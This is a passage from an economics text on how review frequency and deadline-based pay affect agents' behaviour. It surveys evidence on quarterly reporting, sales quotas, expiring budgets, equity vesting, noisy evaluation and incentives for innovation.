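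Kajüter and colleagues (2019) studied firms near the threshold at which Singapore made quarterly reports compulsory. Firms just above and just below the threshold should be much alike, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the rule. According to the SEC's summary, quarterly reporting did not induce short-sighted investment near the threshold, but it did lower the value of smaller firms, perhaps because of the cost of preparing the reports. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the British result, but it applies only to firms near the threshold. Larger companies with more analysts and more active shareholders could respond differently.

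Other researchers found benefits. Downar and colleagues (2018) reported evidence that more frequent disclosure lets shareholders step in sooner and makes it harder for managers to misuse a company's resources. Balakrishnan and Ertan (2017) linked more frequent reporting by banks to improvements in their loan portfolios. A bad loan can look profitable for years, so a bank seeking quick results may lend carelessly and collect the interest. A closer look at its books could discourage that. Whether frequent review favours quick projects depends partly on what the reviewer can see in a report.

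### Fund managers and laboratory subjects

Pressure can also reach a company through its owners. In 2004 the SEC began to require American mutual funds to disclose their holdings quarterly instead of twice a year. Agarwal, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam found that innovation then declined at companies with more of their shares held by the affected funds, although the companies' own reporting schedule had not changed. The likely explanation is that fund managers became less willing to wait for a company's research to pay off once clients could see their holdings more often, and that company managers noticed. The result links the disclosure rule to innovation but does not establish these steps in between. The affected funds may also have chosen companies that differed from others in ways that affect innovation. Still, this is a rare case in which a change in one agent's review interval appeared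 to affect another agent's work.

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems because the researcher decides who reports how often. Bhojraj and Libby (2005) asked experienced financial managers to choose between projects whose near-term earnings conflicted with their total cash flow. When the firm was about to issue shares, the managers more often picked the project they expected to raise earnings and the share price soon. The effect of reporting frequency depended on the projects, with more frequent reports doing harm where they made the better project look worse in the short run. For example, a project with a bad first quarter and an excellent second looks poor in its first quarterly report but good in a semiannual one.

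Davis and colleagues designed their more recent experiment to reproduce the conditions of the theory, and they found modest short-termism. That makes it harder to believe that reporting frequency alone cut capital spending by a fifth in the American firms. However, participants in a laboratory don't risk losing a career or a company. The experiments support the direction of Kraft and colleagues' result better than its size.

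### Why removing reports may not undo the harm

Nallareddy and colleagues found virtually no effect on investment when Britain ended its reporting requirement, just as they had found none when it began. The American and British changes differed in several ways that could explain why adding reports appeared to reduce investment in the United States but not in Britain.

| | United States, 1955–1970 | United Kingdom, 2007 | United Kingdom, 2014 |
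|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rule | More reports required | More reports required | Requirement ended |
| Could firms keep their old schedule? | No | No | Yes |
| Usual content of the reports | Financial figures | Narrative | Narrative |
| Investment afterwards | Fell by 1.5–1.9 percent of assets | No effect found | No effect found |

A rule that adds reports binds every firm it covers, but firms can keep reporting after a requirement is dropped. By October 2016 only 45 firms, or 9 percent of Nallareddy and colleagues' sample, had stopped reporting quarterly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that about 40 percent of the 100 largest listed British companies had stopped by 2017, so large firms may have been quicker to stop, or the pace may have picked up later. Firms that had never given guidance were more likely to stop. They had perhaps felt little quarterly pressure,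 and so had little to gain from its removal.

The small number of British firms also limits what can be learned from them. In Kraft and colleagues' American sample, the effect of 1.9 percent of assets was about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the standard deviation was about 9 percent. If investment varied as much among British firms, the average for 45 firms in one year would have a standard error of about 1.3 percent of assets. Several years of data would reduce that error, but an effect as large as the American one could still be hard to detect.

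Firms may also be reluctant to stop reporting quarterly. British firms that stopped were more likely to lose analysts, and investors might wonder what such firms are hiding. Kraft and colleagues cite a model by Edmans and colleagues (2016) in which managers would like to disclose less to escape short-term pressure, but cannot credibly commit to it. A manager with a good quarter will want to announce it, and once others do so, investors will take a firm's silence as a sign of bad results.

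Firms can keep much of their quarterly reporting after it stops being mandatory. When Austria made quarterly reports optional, most firms shortened the notes and only a few stopped issuing the reports, according to the SEC. American companies often have to give their lenders quarterly or even monthly accounts. In 2024, larger American companies also issued an earnings release with about 92 percent of their quarterly filings, compared with 56 percent for smaller ones. Share prices tend to react to the release rather than the filing that follows it. A company that dropped the filing but kept the release would have less paperwork and still give investors early results.

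Investors' expectations can have the same effect. In the pricing example based on Gigler and colleagues' model, the manager picked whichever project investors expected when shareholder impatience was within a certain range. If investors have come to expect the quick project, a small easing of the pressure might leave the firm inside that range, and the manager would keep choosing the quick project. The same easing might not have mattered to a firm whose investors had always expected the slow project. History can therefore make short-termism easier to create than to remove, provided that some early results still reach the market.

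He and Tian (2013) found that firms covered by more analysts produced fewer patents, and patents with less impact, which they attribute to pressure to meet short-term goals. If they are right, a firm that loses analysts after it stops reporting may become freer to invest in research, but it may also find it more expensive to raise money.

### The sceptical case

Asker and colleagues (2015) found that private firms invested more than public ones, by 3.7 to 6.8 percent of assets, and attributed the gap to short-termism. Their comparison is the one most often cited against sceptics who doubt that stock markets make companies short-sighted. The gap is larger than the one Kraft and colleagues found, as expected, because a stock market listing brings takeover threats, a daily share price and impatient owners as well as regular reports.

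But firms choose whether to go public, and the choice may depend on their plans. A company might list after its best opportunities have passed, or because it needs money for a large investment. Matching firms on size and industry doesn't fully solve this problem. Feldman and colleagues (2021) used American tax returns and found that public firms invested more than private ones in long-term assets, especially research and development. Because careful studies have found opposite results, comparing public and private firms provides weak evidence about short-termism in general and even weaker evidence about reporting frequency.

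Even if managers are short-sighted, the SEC doubts that adding or removing three months between reports would much affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. A project that earns nothing for five years has no earnings to show in either 20 quarterly reports or ten semiannual ones. Longer intervals should help most with decisions whose costs and benefits fall a few months apart. For example, Paul Polman, who ended quarterly reporting as chief executive of Unilever, said managers there no longer discussed whether to delay a brand's launch by a month or two to meet a quarterly commitment.

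Kraft and colleagues' industry comparison counts against this objection, since investment fell most in industries where it took longest to pay off. But some of their firms went from annual to semiannual reports, and others started from different schedules, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of switching between quarterly and semiannual reports, which regulators now debate. Investors may judge a firm quite differently when they get news every three months instead of once a year, but a change from three months to six might have little effect on them.

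The strongest practical objection is that pay matters more than reporting frequency. The SEC suggests that the design of executives' pay and the earnings guidance they give may contribute more to short-termism than the reporting cycle does. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's earnings has a reason to favour them whether the company reports twice or four times a year. In July 2026, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR 2026) argued similarly that any short-termism probably comes from a complex mix of market forces that fewer reports may not address.

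A British lawyer told Nallareddy and colleagues that he or she thought the European Union had acted on quarterly reports because they were an "easy and a symbolic" target. The British government's Kay review of 2012 had also criticised the conduct of directors and asset managers, but legislators considered that harder to change. Frequent reports can still do harm, because one that reveals a poor quarter can lead to a fall in the share price or a manager's dismissal. But if the manager's pay or job depends heavily on short-term results, reporting less often only delays the release of those results.

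### The SEC's proposal of 2026

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let American companies replace their three quarterly reports a year with one semiannual report. They would still file an annual report, and any company could keep reporting quarterly. The SEC estimates that three quarterly reports cost a company about $330,000 to prepare and that one semiannual report would cost about $132,000, so a company that switched would save $198,000 a year in direct compliance costs. It hopes that lighter obligations will encourage more companies to go public or stay public.

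Short-termism is a secondary part of the SEC's case. In its economic analysis, the SEC cites some evidence that less frequent reports could reduce short-termism, but considers the evidence on real business decisions mixed. It gives the historical American studies limited weight because institutional investors, technology and market structure have changed so much since 1970. Kraft and colleagues had argued instead that if those changes have made markets more focused on the short term, their estimate may be a lower bound. Neither inference is secure, because managers may now face more impatient shareholders, but investors also have many other ways to follow a company between reports.

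The disagreement matters because the effects on investment and the cost of capital could each easily be many times larger than the compliance saving, which the SEC can measure with some confidence. In a rough calculation for a company with $1 billion of assets, Kraft and colleagues' lower estimate of 1.5 percent corresponds to $15 million of investment a year. If each extra dollar of investment were worth just 1.3 cents more than it cost, the gain would match the $198,000 saved on compliance. If the company had no debt and less frequent reporting raised its cost of capital by the 0.6 percentage points that Fu and colleagues found, investors would demand about $6 million more a year.

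Alquist and Lewis (2026), in *Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting*, estimate that the proposal would produce monetised benefits of about $394 million a year across all companies. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original comment letters to the SEC opposed the proposal by 8 August, according to a tracker kept by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach. Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, calls the scale of opposition unprecedented for a federal rule. The letters are good evidence that investors want the information, but poor evidence of how managers respond to having to provide it.

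Some investors who might seem likely to gain from longer horizons oppose the proposal. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, endowments and foundations with about $5.2 trillion under management, opposes it in its *Comment Letter on the SEC’s Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026). This opposition is consistent with Gigler and colleagues' model, in which sufficiently patient shareholders gain from frequent reports. The investors may also simply want to know what is happening to their money.

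The SEC's page on the measure, last updated on 31 July, lists it as a proposed rule. It was still a proposal on 24 November, when *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) presented four Wharton professors' view that the proposal overstates the benefits of semiannual reporting and understates its harms.

If the SEC adopts the rule, it will be hard to tell from the results whether quarterly reports cause short-termism. Companies will pick their own schedules, and those that choose semiannual reports may already have had patient shareholders or little to report. Some of them will probably still announce earnings every quarter. A trial that assigned the two schedules at random and limited announcements between reports would be far more informative, but the SEC has not proposed one.

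## Pay and targets that fall due on a date

Changing the reporting calendar leaves many other dates in place. A sales bonus still depends on the quarter's total, a government agency still loses its unspent money at the end of the year, and an executive still becomes free to sell shares on a date the board set years ago. People move sales, spending and effort across these consequence dates because of what happens on them. This doesn't always harm the principal, since a customer who signs on 30 March instead of 2 April may pay the same price for the same product. The principal loses when someone gives up something of value, such as part of the price or a research project, to change the timing.

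### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose a salesperson earns a 5 percent commission on all sales, plus a $20,000 bonus in any quarter in which they sell at least $1 million. In the last week of the quarter, a customer who plans to spend $100,000 next month offers to sign now for a 20 percent discount. The early sale would bring in only $80,000, which costs the salesperson $1,000 in commission. If next quarter's bonus is out of reach either way, whether they gain overall from the early sale depends on how much they have already sold this quarter.

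| Other sales this quarter | Total with the early sale | Salesperson's gain from the early sale |
|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | $780,000 | −$1,000 |
| $910,000 | $990,000 | −$1,000 |
| $930,000 | $1,010,000 | +$19,000 |
| $990,000 | $1,070,000 | +$19,000 |
| $1,050,000 | $1,130,000 | −$1,000 |

The employer loses $20,000 of revenue in every row, but the salesperson gains only if their other sales are between $920,000 and $1 million. Within that range, they might offer a discount well above 20 percent, because each dollar of discount costs them only 5 cents. They could give away up to $400,000 of the employer's revenue before their own loss exceeded the bonus.

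Without the bonus, the early sale would cost the salesperson $1,000 at every level of sales, so they would wait. In this example, quarterly pay does harm only when it has a threshold. A threshold can also delay sales. A salesperson who has no hope of earning this quarter's bonus, or has already earned it, may ask a customer who is ready to sign to wait until the next quarter. The employer then gets its money later and risks losing the customer.

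Most people don't know their final total in advance, so an early sale is worth the bonus multiplied by the chance that the sale decides whether they get it. In the example, the discount is worthwhile if that chance is above 5 percent. Uncertainty therefore weakens the temptation for those closest to the quota but extends it to more people.

### Sales near a deadline

Manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year than in the middle, and less at the beginning. Fiscal years end in different months at different firms, which helps to separate this pattern from seasonal effects. Sales staff could produce it by bringing sales forward, or by working harder as the deadline approaches and easing off afterwards. We can't tell from sales totals alone whether their employers lost anything.

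Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading vendor of business software that paid accelerating commissions, under which two deals in one quarter can earn more than one deal in each of two quarters. Salespeople timed their deals to suit the scheme, and agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close deals. Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. The discounts themselves were a loss to the vendor but not to society, because customers gained what the vendor lost. The scheme could still have been worthwhile if it drew enough extra effort from the salespeople.

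A deadline can distort the review itself when the reviewer also has a target to meet. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. These managers had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower those salespeople's quotas, presumably because even a weak salesperson brings in more this quarter than an empty post. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13 to 15 percent of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

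### Budgets that expire

An expiring budget delays spending, unlike a sales quota, which tends to bring revenue forward. Liebman and Mahoney explain that an organisation unsure of its future needs has reason to hold back a reserve early in the year. If the needs don't arise, it must spend the reserve before the deadline or lose it, so even a poor project is worth more to it than money it can't keep.

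In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that American federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week before it. That week accounted for nearly 9 percent of the year's procurement. Late spending could be harmless or even sensible, since an agency that waits may learn more about what it needs, but information technology projects from the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings. In a 2013 version of the study, Liebman and Mahoney reported that these projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the middle of the rating scale.

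The ratings make this stronger evidence of waste than a seasonal pattern in sales would be. Agencies might leave their most difficult purchases until last, which could explain some of the poor scores. But one federal agency could carry unused technology money into the next year, and its technology projects showed neither a year-end rush of spending nor a drop in quality. One agency is not conclusive evidence, but it is a useful comparison because it still had an annual budget and the only thing missing was the penalty for leaving money unspent.

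In Liebman and Mahoney's model of agency spending, letting agencies keep unused funds raises welfare by up to 13 percent. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the researchers set the conditions that Congress should not take the saved money for other purposes or cut later budgets to match. Otherwise agencies would probably refuse the offer. The researchers also accept that a deadline has some value, because agencies without one may procrastinate.

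### Shares that vest

Companies often pay executives partly in shares and options that vest on a schedule set in advance, meaning that the executive gains full rights to them on those dates. Executives tend to sell shares when their equity vests, so they care more than usual about that quarter's share price. In Stein's model of borrowed earnings, this would be a temporary rise in π, the weight the manager puts on today's price.

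Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* that growth in research and capital spending fell in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity was due to vest. In a 2012 draft, Edmans and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity went with an annualised fall in investment growth of 0.2 percent of total assets, or 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that would be about $2 million a year.

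The timing of the grants makes this study more convincing than most research on executive pay. A board may offer short-term incentives because the company has few long-term prospects, and low investment would then be a cause of the contract rather than a result of it. But the amount that vests in a given quarter depends on grants made several years earlier, when the board probably did not know what opportunities the company would have that quarter. Some doubt remains, because a four-year grant could end at the same time as a four-year building programme that the board approved along with it.

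It is harder to tell whether the companies lost anything. Edmans (2019) points out in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that even if incentives cause an action, the action may not erode long-term value. A company that invests less in a vesting quarter may have delayed a purchase by three months, abandoned a valuable project or abandoned a bad one. Edmans and colleagues also found that companies gave more positive earnings guidance in these quarters, and that analysts raised their forecasts. This is consistent with companies trying to lift the share price, but the guidance could also have been accurate, especially if lower spending was about to raise earnings.

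### What executives would give up

In the autumn of 2003, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). They asked what each company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80 percent said their company would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 percent said it would change its accounting assumptions.

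A second question tested whether respondents would give up a worthwhile project to meet the earnings target. The project would return 16 percent, and the company's cost of capital was 12 percent. However, taking it on would reduce the current quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average probability of taking the project |
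|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The largest drop, 21 percentage points, comes where the project would turn a met forecast into a missed one. This fits a reward that depends only on meeting the forecast, but the last row does not. A company that will miss by 50 cents anyway has already lost any reward for meeting the forecast, so it should be as willing to take the project as a company that is safely above. Graham and colleagues were surprised that it wasn't. Only 12 percent of respondents were more willing to take the project at $1.40 than at $1.80. Executives apparently expect a bigger miss to harm them more, as it would if the share price fell further with each cent of the miss.

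The survey's best-known finding is that 78 percent of executives would sacrifice value for smoother earnings. Of all those surveyed, 52 percent would make a small sacrifice, 24 percent a moderate one and 2 percent a large one. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), Graham and colleagues give an example from the interviews of how much value can be at stake. A prominent company had four very valuable long-term projects and enough capital for all of them, but pursued only two because its chief financial officer feared missing the next few quarters' targets. It lost the value of the other two unless it took them up later.

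Bonuses seem to matter less than careers. About 77 percent of respondents agreed that meeting targets helps the management team's outside reputation, while 40 percent said that it helps employees earn bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." The same danger led the agent in the four-quarter example to abandon the slow project. The survey may understate the role of bonuses, though, because, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge, executives may be more willing to admit caring about the share price than about their bonus.

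Only about a tenth of the executives approached took part, and they described beliefs and hypothetical choices instead of actions. Graham and colleagues suggest that the behaviour's true extent may be greater, since people don't readily admit to destroying value. That seems plausible, although many of these executives weren't embarrassed by it. Of the 20 interviewed for the 2005 study, 15 thought that every company would or should take such steps, provided they stayed within accounting rules and didn't sacrifice too much.

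### Research spending near profit forecasts

Some companies appear to hold back research spending to meet profit forecasts. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) used data on about 1,500 American firms from 1990 to 2018 to compare companies whose annual profits just met analysts' forecasts with companies that just missed them. Growth in research and development spending was 4.4 percentage points lower at the companies that just met the forecast, but there was no clear difference in capital expenditure. Accounting rules help to explain the contrast. A company must subtract research spending from profit at once but spreads the cost of equipment over several years, so cutting research is a much quicker way to raise this year's profit.

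Managers had good reason to meet the forecast. Those who just met it received 3.6 percent more pay than those who just missed it and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, against an average departure rate of 12.3 percent. Terry warns that none of these differences measures the effect of meeting a forecast. Companies end up just above the forecast partly because they cut research, so the differences are a sign of manipulation rather than a fair comparison.

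The cuts may have been more than a delay. Over the next four years, growth in the number of patents was 23 percent lower at companies that had just met the forecast. But relative to its usual variation, the drop was less than half as large when Terry weighted patents by market value or citations, so many of the missing patents may have been minor.

Terry then asks why boards put up with this pressure. In the model, managers enjoy research for the prestige and the larger company it brings, so they would spend more on it than shareholders want. A penalty for missing the profit forecast restrains them, because each dollar of research lowers profit and makes a miss more likely. A manager treats an extra dollar of research as costing

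1 − φ + θ*f*,

where φ is the manager's private benefit from that dollar, θ is the penalty for a miss and *f* is the amount by which the dollar raises the chance of one. Shareholders want the manager to treat it as costing exactly 1. In the simplest version of the model, the board achieves this by setting the penalty so that θ*f* equals φ.

In the full model, which Terry fitted to company data, φ is about 0.09 and the penalty offsets only 0.024 of it on average. A heavier penalty would restrain managers further, but it would also lead more of them to cut research sharply when profits were close to the forecast. Even this partial restraint raises the average company's value by about 1.25 percent. The economy as a whole loses, because other companies build on research and customers share in its benefits. Without the pressure, annual growth would be 0.047 percentage points higher, against a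 baseline of 2 percent, and output would be about 0.25 percent higher after five years. Welfare would rise by the equivalent of about 1.1 percent more consumption.

The estimate of lost growth depends heavily on how Terry builds the model. Alternative versions give estimates between 0.018 and 0.060 percentage points a year, and Terry's 2017 draft gave 0.1. The gain to shareholders also follows partly from the model's assumptions. Boards in the model choose the penalty that maximises the company's value and are free to choose none, so removing it can't make the company more valuable. Terry uses data to estimate the size of the gain, but doesn't test whether real boards choose so well. Shareholders could lose from the pressure too if managers had no taste for excessive research, or if investors imposed the pressure against the board's wishes.

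Terry's model also implies that a pile-up of results just above a target is a poor guide to how much the target matters. A manager who can predict profits accurately cuts research only when the cut will decide whether the company meets the target, while one who can't makes cuts more generally, as a precaution. When predictions are less accurate, fewer companies land just above the target, but the effect on growth is larger. A principal who sees no sign of manipulation near a target therefore can't conclude that the target is harmless.

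## Noisy results and the punishment of early failure

In most work, luck can affect results over a short period more than the quality of the work does. If the principal punishes bad results without allowing for luck, the agent has a reason to choose work whose results vary less, even if that work is worth less in total.

### How often a sound strategy shows a loss

Suppose a strategy gains *m* on average in each period, and luck adds or subtracts a random amount with a standard deviation of *s*. Over *n* periods, the expected gain is *nm*. If luck in one period has no bearing on luck in the next, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total grows only to *s*√*n*. The signal-to-noise ratio is the expected total divided by its standard deviation:

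*nm* / (*s*√*n*) = √*n* × *m*/*s*.

A scoring window four times as long therefore doubles the ratio. The table compares this sound strategy with an unsound one that loses *m* per period on average, assuming that *m* is one tenth of *s* and that luck follows a normal distribution (the bell curve).

| Periods in the scoring window | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance that the sound strategy shows a loss | Chance that the unsound strategy shows a loss |
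|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 46% | 54% |
| 16 | 0.4 | 34% | 66% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 16% | 84% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 2% | 98% |

A loss in a single period is very weak evidence about the strategy. A principal who initially thought the two strategies equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that the agent has the sound one from 50 to 46 percent. After an overall loss across 100 periods, the estimate should fall to 16 percent.

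Suppose the principal dismisses the agent after any loss. With a review every period, an agent using the sound strategy has a 5 percent chance of surviving five reviews. With a review every 16 periods, it has an 8 percent chance of surviving six reviews, which cover 96 periods. With a single review after 100 periods, its chance of survival is 84 percent.

An agent who foresees this may look for a safer strategy. Suppose one gains half as much per period but has a standard deviation equal to its average gain. It shows a loss in 16 percent of one-period reviews, so the agent has a 42 percent chance of surviving five of them. The principal gets half as much per period, but the agent is much more likely to keep the job. Slow projects are at a particular disadvantage because their average gain is often close to zero at first, while luck affects their results as much as ever. The agent on the slow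 project in the four-quarter example was certain to have nothing to show, but noisy results put even an agent with a steady average gain at risk.

The harm depends on how the principal responds to a loss. The employers in Holmström's model of careers give noisy output little weight, so one bad period would hardly change their minds. A longer review period also helps less when luck persists. If a poor market lasts all year, an employer may learn little more about a salesperson from twelve months of sales figures than from one.

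### Well-measured and badly measured work

Most agents have several tasks, and a principal can usually measure some of them better than others. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) shows how strong rewards for the well-measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest. In one of its examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

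In the simplest case, the principal can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best reward for each unit of measured work is then

*v*₁ − *kv*₂,

where *v*₁ is the value of a unit of measured work, *v*₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured work that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. If *v*₁ is 10, *v*₂ is 16 and *k* is one half, the principal should pay 2 per unit, although each unit is worth 10. If *v*₂ is 20, the principal should pay nothing. When the measured task is also noisy and the agent dislikes risk, any positive reward should be smaller still.

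Holmström and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential and the agent can move attention freely between tasks. This holds even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. The proof depends on people doing some work without a bonus, because otherwise they would do nothing for a fixed wage. This assumption seems reasonable for most teachers and builders.

Slow work can be measured badly over a short period even if a longer one would measure it well, so a principal who pays generously for each quarter's output should expect less slow work. The closest case in Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis is the upkeep of an asset, such as a machine or a shop's reputation, whose value is hard to observe from one period to the next. They argue that an employer should offer only weak rewards for current output if the employee might neglect the asset to produce more. An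 agent who owns the asset bears the loss from neglecting it and can safely have stronger rewards. Fast-food chains of the time fit this pattern. The owner of a franchised restaurant paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive pay.

Another remedy is to give well-measured and badly measured tasks to different people. A firm could pay one team for quarterly results on quick projects and pay another a salary to work on slow ones. But the agent in this model already knows how to do each task. Much slow work is finding out whether something works at all, and an early failure can be useful in that kind of work.

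### Tolerating early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies an agent who works for two periods. In each period the agent can use a conventional method, try a new one or shirk. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, the agent learns that it is better than the conventional one.

Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be a good one, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, or a dud, which never succeeds. Its first trial therefore succeeds with probability 0.4. An exploring agent tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the conventional one if it fails. This agent can expect 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 successes over the two periods. An agent who uses the conventional method throughout can expect 1.00, so exploring is slightly better.

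If the principal dismisses the agent after a failure in the first period, exploring yields 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72 successes on average, while the conventional method yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent whose pay is proportional to successes will now stick with the conventional method. A bonus for success in the first period would also encourage the agent to choose the conventional method.

The principal can't see which method the agent used, but the order of the results gives some indication.

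| Results in the two periods | Probability with the conventional method | Probability when the agent explores |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Success, then failure | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Failure, then success | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A success followed by a failure is a strong sign that the agent did not explore. Manso's best contract for exploration pays nothing for that sequence but pays for two successes and for a failure followed by a success, so two agents with one success each can earn different amounts. If the new method is risky enough, an early failure can be better evidence of exploration than two successes, and the contract may pay for it. But an agent who shirks can also fail early, so the contract has to pay well for later success too.

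The principal must be able to promise this later pay in advance. If the principal could offer only a separate contract for each period, rewarding early success would encourage the agent to use the conventional method, and rewarding early failure would encourage shirking. When the new method takes enough extra effort, the principal cannot persuade the agent to explore with any series of short contracts. In the model, the threat of dismissal does harm if the agent is tempted by the conventional method, but it can help if the agent is tempted to shirk.

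A principal can tolerate failure and still review the agent often. An agent who explores needs to know whether the first trial failed in order to change course, so the principal in Manso's model should give prompt feedback without attaching a penalty. This corresponds to a review schedule with a short review interval and a late scoring window.

It can be hard to convince people that failure is acceptable. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches. The team aimed for a failure rate of 30 percent, but only 10 percent of its experiments failed in the first year. Its leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

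### The lemonade stand experiment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 periods. Each player chose a location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy that had worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed a very different product, so a player who only moved the stand there would earn less at first.

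Ederer and Manso assigned players at random to different pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Share of players at the best location in the final period |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 periods | 80% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 periods, but the game ends early if profits from the first 10 are too low | 45% |
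| The same, with a payment to the player if the game ends early | 65% |

The most successful scheme paid players only for their profits in the last 10 periods, which left out the periods when they were still learning. It counted half as many periods as ordinary profit sharing, so its advantage did not come from a longer scoring window. The differences between schemes also did not come from how often players learned their results, because they saw their profits after every period under every scheme. Players on a fixed wage could also explore without losing money, but they did so less systematically. Only 55 percent kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82 percent of players paid for the last 10 periods.

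The threat of an early end undid most of the benefit of later pay. Players could avoid an early end by following the old manager's advice, so exploring became the main way to lose. The experiment clearly shows that early consequences can discourage exploration, but Ederer and Manso had designed the game so that exploring would be worthwhile. If the business district had been the best location, the same tolerance for early failure would have encouraged players to waste time elsewhere.

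### Scientists on long and short funding cycles

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for the same effect among US biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, typically appointed scientists for five years and let them change direction freely. Its first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment received two more years of funding while they looked for other support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, gave grants of three to five years for specific projects and was less forgiving at renewal.

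Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed grants from NIH or other funders. They estimate that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointment, so a review after three years would have found no benefit.

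HHMI appointees are hard to compare with the prize winners because HHMI chooses scientists it expects to do exceptional work. Its appointees had stronger records than the prize winners before the appointment, and their output had recently been rising. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees, but could match the two groups only on things they could observe, such as publications and funding. The blog Nintil compares the problem to choosing between fund managers with equally good records, some of whom are skilled and some merely lucky. The lucky ones will do worse in later years even if everyone works under the same conditions. The blog also notes that a simpler comparison of changes in each group's output puts the rise in top papers at 43 percent.

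Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more "flops", papers that attracted fewer citations than any of the scientist's earlier work. They see this as a sign of riskier projects and argue that HHMI's choice of talented people is a less likely explanation. However, flops rose roughly in line with total output, so the increase may just reflect more papers. HHMI scientists also had more money, more freedom and better feedback, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the longer review cycle. It suggests that patient funding helps, but gives little indication of how much of the benefit comes from the timing of reviews.

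A later study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), gives more direct evidence that reviewers penalise risk. It examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk in four ways, including how far a scientist had moved from earlier work. Depending on the measure, the riskiest tenth of grants were between 9.5 and 24.4 percent less likely to be renewed than the safest tenth. The penalty was larger for novice scientists, who presumably have fewer other results to show. Some of it may be justified, since a funder has good reason to end projects that are making no progress. But among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that reviewers may be too strict.

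Even if reviewers penalise risk, a longer grant may not change what scientists do. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research. Nature reports that the researchers randomly varied the grant from $100,000 to $2 million and from two to ten years. This avoids HHMI's selection problem but relies on what people say they would do. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure and so could not easily lose their jobs. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 percent changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

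The tenure result fits the theory well. A five-year grant offers limited protection to someone whose university will still decide in year three whether to keep them. The effects are small, which is a reason to doubt that slightly longer grants would do much on their own. HHMI's appointments were a much bigger change, with renewals that could extend support for a decade or more.

### When looking changes the taste for risk

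Frequent reviews may discourage risky work even when nobody is dismissed or paid according to the results. *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) proposes that investors feel losses more strongly than gains and check their portfolios often, even when saving for retirement. This combination, called myopic loss aversion, could explain why investors have demanded such high returns to hold shares instead of bonds. In the paper's simulations, the extra return on shares matched what loss-averse investors would require if they evaluated their portfolios about once a year.

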